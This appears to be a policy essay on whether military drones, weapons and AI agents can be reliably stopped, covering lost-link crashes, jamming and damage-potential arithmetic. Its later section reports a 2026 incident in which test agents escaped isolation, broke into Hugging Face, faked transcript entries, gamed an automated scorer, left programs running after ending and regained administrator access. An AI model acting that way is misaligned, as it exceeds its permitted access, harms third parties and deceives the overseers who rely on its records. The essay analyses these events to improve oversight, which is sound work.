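None of the accounts describes a system that acted to keep itself running. The best evidence is that the two aircraft followed commands once their links returned. The Fire Scout landed where its operators told it to, and the Reaper's controller was able to fly it into a mountain, which would not be expected if the aircraft had been avoiding destruction. Both had kept flying until then because commands were not getting through.

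The Patriot cases did not involve a failure to respond to a stop order either. One crew approved a launch that it could have refused, and the other released a system that was set to fire by itself. The causes were misplaced trust and a misunderstood setting. The drone-boat accidents look like ordinary faults and mistakes, though less public information is available about them.

These cases provide little evidence about how likely an agent is to resist being stopped. None of the machines resisted, but nothing in the accounts suggests that any of them had information that people could stop it.

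Investigators could also miss resistance if they were not looking for it. They would need to know whether the stop order arrived, whether the system acknowledged it, and what the system did in the minutes before it lost contact. Sometimes they have little to examine. In May 2009, a Predator drone lost its return link and did not come back to base. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) states that nobody recovered the aircraft or found a crash site. A lost link is still by far the most plausible explanation for such a case, because lost links are common and the explanation does not require the aircraft to have a goal. It would be less satisfying if the system were an agent that could choose its own route or change its radio settings.

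### The means of stopping that engineers build in

Most large military drones have a lost-link routine, instructions the aircraft follows when commands stop arriving. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation, MQ-9A, T/N 12-4175*, which covers a 2017 crash, shows in detail how one works and how it can fail.

A Reaper drone receives commands over an uplink, and a separate downlink lets the crew see what the aircraft is doing. If the drone loses its uplink, it follows a stored route called the "emergency mission". One crew flies the mission by satellite, then hands the drone to a second crew near the airfield for landing. The landing crew has to replace the stored route with its own.

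On 6 May 2017, a landing crew in the Middle East tried to send a drone a new route, but the route never reached the aircraft. The only confirmation was a warning message that appeared briefly on the pilot's lower screen, and he believed he had seen it. The landing crew also switched off the satellite modem early, a common practice that freed the first crew for other work. This removed the only other channel for controlling the drone.

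Twenty minutes later, a second Reaper, which was on the ground and transmitting at high power, drowned out the downlink, and the crew could no longer see what its aircraft was doing. After about a minute, the crew followed procedure and cut the uplink so that the drone would fly its emergency mission. The drone flew the old emergency mission, which took it away from the airfield with its transmitters off. Neither crew could reach it again, and it ran out of fuel two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed.

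The drone followed its program, though two people watching it closely might have concluded that it was fleeing. The failure was that the people were working from a different version of the plan than the one on board, and the system showed the crew only momentarily which version was loaded.

A flight termination system ends a flight on command by cutting the engine, opening a parachute or setting off a charge. It usually has its own receiver and power supply so that a fault in the flight computer cannot disable it. The launch-vehicle device that Steene and Jenks cite ends the flight automatically. Such systems can also go off by accident. The military aviation blog Christian Fighter Pilot relays a Pentagon test report that an operator's headset wire pressed the space bar and triggered a Fire Scout's self-destruct mechanism, though the blogger thought the headlines about it were sensationalist.

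A safety pilot in the cockpit of an experimental aircraft can take over from the software. The X-62A carried pilots for this purpose while AI agents flew it. A pilot on board does not need a radio link and can feel that something is wrong before any instrument shows it. But the method suits testing better than war, since a main reason for building drones is to keep people out of danger.

Loitering munitions circle over an area before diving at a target. With some, such as the American Switchblade, the operator watches the target through the munition's camera and can abort the dive. This helps when a civilian walks into view, but only while the video and command links both work.

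### How much happens before the stop

Scharre argues that the danger of a failing weapon depends on its "damage potential", the damage it could do before a person can correct it. Damage potential rises with the power of the weapon, the speed of its engagements, the ammunition it carries, the area it can reach, and the delay before someone intervenes. He compares four weapons for attacking radars, two real and two hypothetical, and supposes that all four use the same faulty software to recognize targets.

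| Weapon | How it operates | What the fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | Flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar the operator has chosen | Hits one wrong target, if one is within its narrow field of view |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | Searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours | Hits one wrong target, with far more chances to find one |
| Drone that needs approval | Searches widely but asks a person before each strike | Proposes wrong targets, which the person can refuse |
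| Drone that needs no approval | Searches widely and strikes by itself | Hits wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

The software fails in the same way each time, but the consequences grow as the weapon is allowed to operate over a larger area and for longer. After a bad strike by a HARM or a Harpy, operators can stop launching them, although they may not be able to recall Harpies already in the air.

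The delay matters because a failing system can keep attacking until the order to stop gets through. Suppose a failing drone attacks once every 20 seconds, and its operator takes 60 seconds to notice the mistake, 30 to decide what to do and 10 to get the order through. The drone stops after 100 seconds, having attacked five times, at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 seconds.

A faster radio would not help much. If transmission took one second instead of ten, the order would arrive after 91 seconds and the drone would still have made five attacks. Halving the time it takes to notice the mistake would prevent one of them. If the drone had to wait for approval before each attack, the same slow operator could stop it after the first, because it could not fire while it waited.

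Operators can take much longer than 60 seconds to notice a problem. Scharre points to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover a valve that had stuck open, partly because its indicator light had also failed. The Fire Scout's operators knew at once that they had lost contact and still needed at least 20 minutes. In that time the imaginary drone could make 60 attacks. If it carried only 12 missiles, it would run out in less than four minutes, well before the operator could stop it.

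The problem gets worse with more drones, because identical drones share the same flaws. If 50 of these drones fail together and five never receive the stop order, the 45 that receive it make 225 attacks before stopping. The other five fire all 60 missiles they carry between them, for a total of 285 attacks. Scharre contrasts this with human error, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment.

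Better reliability does not necessarily make up for this. For example, a drone that needs human approval might make one wrong attack every 200 missions, while an autonomous drone might fail only once every 1,000 missions but then fire all 12 of its missiles. The autonomous drone would fail a fifth as often but average 12 wrong attacks per 1,000 missions, compared with five. Testing can lower the failure rate but will not bring it to zero. Scharre cites estimates that even rigorously tested software can contain 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines. For the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines, that would be 2,000 to 10,000 errors, although most software errors are harmless.

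His argument depends on the person being an effective safeguard, and the Tornado's loss shows that the person may not be. Scharre similarly writes that a steering wheel in a self-driving car gives an inattentive passenger at highway speed only "the illusion of control". Human approval also takes time that a defender may not have. The same Patriot force engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. Against a barrage, requiring a person to approve every shot could lead to more deaths than using the automatic mode.

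### Jamming, spoofing and drones that finish without a link

Officers' more basic objection to relying on a stop command is that an enemy will attack the channel that carries it. The enemy can jam the signal with noise or spoof it by sending a false one, such as a forged order or a false satellite position. In the 2017 crash, a friendly drone parked on the ground jammed the Reaper by accident, which shows how easily a link can fail.

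Designers have to choose what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operators. If it keeps operating until it receives a stop order, an enemy who jams the link also blocks that order, but if it operates only while it keeps receiving permission, the enemy can stop it by jamming. Better radios make jamming harder, but designers still have to choose.

Scharre expected in 2016 that armed forces might want autonomous weapons for places where they could not communicate. The war in Ukraine has since made this an everyday problem, because both sides jam small drones heavily. Some drones now carry software that locks onto a target through the camera and completes the attack after the radio link fails. Operators control others through a thin fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, so the operator can still call off the attack, but the cable adds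 weight, limits range and can snag or break. Onboard guidance avoids these drawbacks, but nobody can call off the attack after the link fails.

A drone that locks onto a target for its last few seconds of flight is much like a HARM, provided a person chose the target. A drone that also searches for targets without a communications link is more concerning. It resembles the most dangerous weapon in Scharre's comparison, and a promise to be able to deactivate it would mean little over the territory where it is most likely to be used.

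### What the remedies cost

Cryptographic authentication, such as a digital signature, would keep a weapon from obeying planted stop orders the way some language models did, but it does nothing against jamming. It also adds a new way to fail, because the weapon couldn't tell a genuine order sent without the right code from a forgery.

IFF, which also relies on codes, showed this drawback in 2003, when it failed at both ends. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted version had performed "very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises. Trench Art recounts that after the F/A-18 was lost, commanders told pilots to use the unencrypted version because it was more reliable. An army that introduced authenticated stop commands would have to distribute and update the keys under the same conditions. It could require less proof for an order to stop than for an order to fire, which would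 make genuine stop orders more reliable but also make it easier for the enemy to forge them.

Limits on time and area, like those in Directive 3000.09, work without a communications link, but they make a weapon less useful militarily. A HARM is safer than a Harpy because it searches a smaller area for less time, but whoever launches it must already know roughly where the radar is. With tighter limits, a force needs better intelligence and more launches to destroy the same number of targets.

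The limits also differ in how easily an enemy or a fault can undermine them. An area limit depends on the weapon's estimate of its own position, which spoofed satellite signals can corrupt. A time limit is harder to defeat, and a fuel limit is harder still. Running out of fuel finally stopped the Reaper in 2017, but only after more than two hours and in a place nobody had chosen.

The third remedy is to make safe behavior the default, so that a weapon that loses its link holds fire, returns home or lands. This covers failures that nobody has noticed as well as those that prevent a stop order from arriving. But the default can fail, as the Fire Scout's did, or be out of date, as the Reaper's was. It also gives an enemy a reason to jam. If an enemy jams 40 of 100 attack drones and the rule is that jammed drones must turn back, the attacker loses 40 missions. Without the rule, all 100 continue,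 including any that have started to attack the wrong targets.

Whether it is worse to let the drones continue or to stop them depends on where they are. Over open sea with only warships nearby, an attacker might reasonably let them continue. Over a town, stopping them could be worth the loss of 40 missions. A commander can choose before launch, when there is time to think, but only if the designers have made the default adjustable and the crew can confirm which setting is loaded.

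The default could also change during the flight. A drone that loses its link while still searching would turn back, while one whose operator had already approved a particular target would finish the attack. Jamming would disrupt the search but would not save an approved target. The drawback is a short period in which nobody can call off the strike, even if an ambulance drives up beside the target.

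## Incident reports: AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI and ran on its servers, so stopping them did not depend on a radio link that could be jammed or lost. But OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended.

Under Paragraph J, a state should be able to respond when a system demonstrates unintended behavior. It can do so only if someone sees the behavior, recognizes it as unintended, and knows whose system it is. In July, two companies each had part of this knowledge.

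### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access.

Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

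| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI staff to a test in which agents were using an earlier message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy activity by agents crashed an internal service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, replaced it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
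| 8–10 July | Agents set up a new message board, reached the internet and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own infrastructure | OpenAI stopped the test, found the link to Hugging Face and informed the company |
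| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI finished shutting down the research model and related models |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems but could not stop the agents themselves, many of which had already ended by then. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the most important coordinators, ended at the same moment. METR's investigators do not know why. They suspect that some outside process killed the agents, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. This event may have slowed the attack as much as anything people did deliberately.

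### Warnings that nobody acted on

OpenAI's staff had seen unintended behavior well before July. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. A month later, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test but let the test continue. OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests 23 days after that alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

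The test itself may have made the June decision harder. An agent's task in ExploitGym is to break into software, so an agent attacking the wrong target looks much like one doing its job. The behavior was unintended only because of what the agents were attacking. An armed force would have the same difficulty with a cyber agent sent to enter enemy networks. A duty officer who sees it probing an unfamiliar server can't tell from the probing alone whether something has gone wrong.

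One remedy is to decide in advance what counts as unintended, as engineers do for a rocket that leaves its course. For example, a rule might require any test to stop if an agent reaches the internet without permission. This rule would have applied in May, more than six weeks before the attack. It would also stop some harmless runs. Researchers who lose three days of work to a false alarm have a reason to ask for exceptions, and officers have a much stronger reason during an operation.

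Perez describes a case in which people failed to use even a simple stop button. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The hazard was visible and anyone was allowed to press the button. At OpenAI, the hazard was far less obvious, and leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how significant the message board was.

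The agents also made themselves harder to observe. METR's investigators found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent did. Those they found were small experiments and easy to spot. The agents' written reasoning about tampering concerned an automated scorer, not people, but a person relying on the same records would also have read false entries.

No agent reported what the others were doing, though a search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered alerting a person. Soares and colleagues would want a corrigible agent at least to report a broken safety measure. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but most continued. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

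### Finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face could see the attack but did not know that it came from OpenAI's agents. OpenAI, which could have stopped them, did not know either. Both companies were still unaware of this on 17 July, when they were in contact and OpenAI asked about its own data.

OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

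The delay allowed agents to keep working inside OpenAI's systems during the week between the end of the attack and the company's response. On 19 July, they gained control of much of the infrastructure on which the tests ran.

A military version of this problem might involve two allies that have both endorsed the Declaration and have a working off switch for their own systems. Suppose an agent defending country A's networks follows an intruder into a network belonging to country B. B's technicians see an unknown attacker and block it, but they do not know whom to call. A's operators do not know that anything is wrong, because the agent is still reporting progress. Paragraph J includes no commitment to make agents identifiable or to keep a contact point for such cases.

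Allies could agree on both. Armed forces would find identification harder to accept for agents that operate against an enemy, because they usually want such agents to be untraceable. The owner of a covert agent therefore cannot expect the victim to report a mistake and has to rely on its own monitoring.

### Did any agent try to avoid shutdown?

METR's investigators do not report any agent acting to avoid being shut down, though their investigation contains little evidence of how the agents would have responded to a shutdown. They ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts for behavior such as deceiving people and evading security checks, but none was specifically for attempts to avoid shutdown. The investigation also covered events only up to 13 July, a week before OpenAI began to shut the agents down deliberately.

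The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. They found no case of it lying to them but were not confident they would have noticed.

The evidence found suggests that the agents were pursuing their task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that between 30 and 40 percent of its tasks may be impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents given such tasks looked for a way to fool the scorer. An automated review of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals classified 97 as interested in information about the scorer or access to it.

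Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR's investigators think the agents' more important motive was to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents already had a way to generate the answers but assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

OpenAI likewise describes the agents' actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

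Agents came closest to showing reluctance when other agents asked them to stop. Some experiments on the message board could succeed only if one agent risked crashing or ended its run early, so coordinators looked for volunteers. One volunteer wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" its remaining budget. It then appears to have agreed, because the experiment could help many others and it expected its own attempt to fail anyway.

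This behavior is consistent with the theory that agents avoid shutdown when staying on helps them reach a goal, though an agent with a strong drive to survive would not act this way. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of passing, worth 100 points, so continuing is worth 1 point to it. If ending its run would raise the expected scores of 200 other agents by 1 point each, and it counts their scores as well as its own, ending is worth 200 points, so it would readily do so. It might still interfere with a command to shut down the whole group, since every agent would then lose its score, but the investigation did not test this.

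The group's work also continued after individual agents ended. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a second agent with a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. Some agents left programs running that sent information to the board after the agents had finished. Others saved their notes on the board because resets could erase their memory. These steps all served the task, but they also made stopping any one agent less effective.

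When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, the agents responded mildly in the examples METR's investigators give. One considered whether it could obtain a new credential for another service, then decided to wait. Another took the loss of access for a technical fault and also decided to wait. A third posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked. These examples cover only a few agents, which were losing access to one target rather than being switched off.

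### What OpenAI had to switch off

OpenAI needed several steps to deactivate its agents, although it controlled the servers they ran on. On 20 July, it stopped the active ExploitGym tests. Early that day, responders also removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more saved version, which it had overlooked because the version was little used.

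Paragraph J refers to deactivating "systems", and each of these steps deactivated a different system. The term could mean a single agent, the test that launched it, the model behind it, or every copy and descendant of that model. A ministry that buys an AI model would need to specify which of these its stop order covers and keep a list of the copies. Otherwise, an operator could truthfully report that the system was off while another copy was still running.

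Shutting down the agents would not have removed what they left behind, either. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had stored, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI erased the first message board when it replaced the crashed service on 6 July, but agents had built another within three days. The research model had been in training while agents were using the first board, so it may have learned during training that such boards were useful. After a shutdown, engineers therefore have to clean up the network and check what the model has learned before they restart it.

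### Two cases with different delays

In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Nobody detected this until August, so an off switch could not have helped in the intervening weeks. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, the victim noticed the attack while it was happening.

OpenAI was in a better position to respond in September, when the behavior occurred in its own training run. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent got past a network restriction on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models. Because OpenAI had detected the behavior itself and owned the agent, it had the authority to stop it and did not need to compare evidence with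 anyone. It had also just learned from the July incident what a small breach could lead to.

### Perez's count of 1,213 incidents

Three incidents at two organizations do not show how often people manage to stop a misbehaving system. In a broader count, Perez found no stop in about 80 percent of harmful incidents.

When a system causing informational, economic or societal harm could have been stopped, the legal or institutional means to force a stop were usually lacking. For example, a company can easily switch off a chatbot that spreads a false story about someone, but the victim may have no power to make the company do so.

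For physical harms and agents, the usual gap was technical. A physical system may do its damage before a command can reach it. With an agent, Perez argues, control is spread over many parties, and stopping the activity at one point may leave it running at another. The Hugging Face incident fits this description. Hugging Face could block access to its own systems, and the company hosting an outside server that the agents used could shut down that server, but only OpenAI could shut down the models.

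The two language models came from different companies and classified the incidents separately, under rules that Perez had fixed in advance. This guards against one model's quirks and against adjusting the rules to fit the results. But models trained on similar text can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not prove that they are right. A short news report may also omit that someone stopped the system.

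The selection of cases matters even more, because if an operator stops a system before it does any harm, there may be no incident to report. The 80 percent figure therefore applies to harmful incidents. The share of all malfunctions that people fail to stop could be much lower, so the figure should not be read as the failure rate of a military off switch.

### Who can switch off a military's AI model

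Armed forces that use a commercial model may share control of it with the company that built it. Anthropic and the Pentagon have been in dispute over whether a vendor can disable a model that the military has deployed. Whether this is technically possible depends largely on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On the vendor's servers | The vendor, and the military for its own use | The military can lose the model because of a decision made elsewhere |
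| On the military's servers | The military, and the vendor only if it has kept some form of access | The vendor may not see misbehavior and cannot recall the model by itself |
| On board a vehicle or weapon | Whoever can reach it by radio or by hand | A lost link leaves nobody in control |

Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June, after the export-control order, is an example of the first arrangement. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through a program run with the government. These defenders lost access along with everyone else. Perez cites a press report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down the public model. A vendor can evidently stop a hosted model quickly, even for users who depend on it and have done nothing wrong.

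An armed force can avoid this by running the model on its own servers, but it must then also monitor the model itself. OpenAI designed the research model, ran it on its own machines and employed specialists in its behavior, yet failed for weeks to notice what its agents were doing. A military unit given a finished model would probably know less about it. The vendor could help by reviewing the model's records, but a unit that handles secret material may be unable to share them.

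Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it, including the model, the accounts it uses and the networks it passes through. This suits the third arrangement least, since there are few such points once a weapon is in flight. In the other two, safety would not depend solely on the vendor's cooperation or the military's alertness. However, each additional switch also gives an enemy, or a vendor in a commercial dispute, another way to turn off a properly working system.

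In 2025, the research organization RAND assessed last-resort options for an AI that has escaped its operators' control altogether. Such measures have to work without the operators' help, so they must act on the computers and networks that the AI depends on, which other people also use. Nobody needed them in July, because ordinary steps such as revoking credentials and ending programs were enough once the two companies knew where to look. A government considering a more drastic measure would also have to know where the AI was running, and OpenAI was still finding a version of its model nine days into a search of only its own servers.
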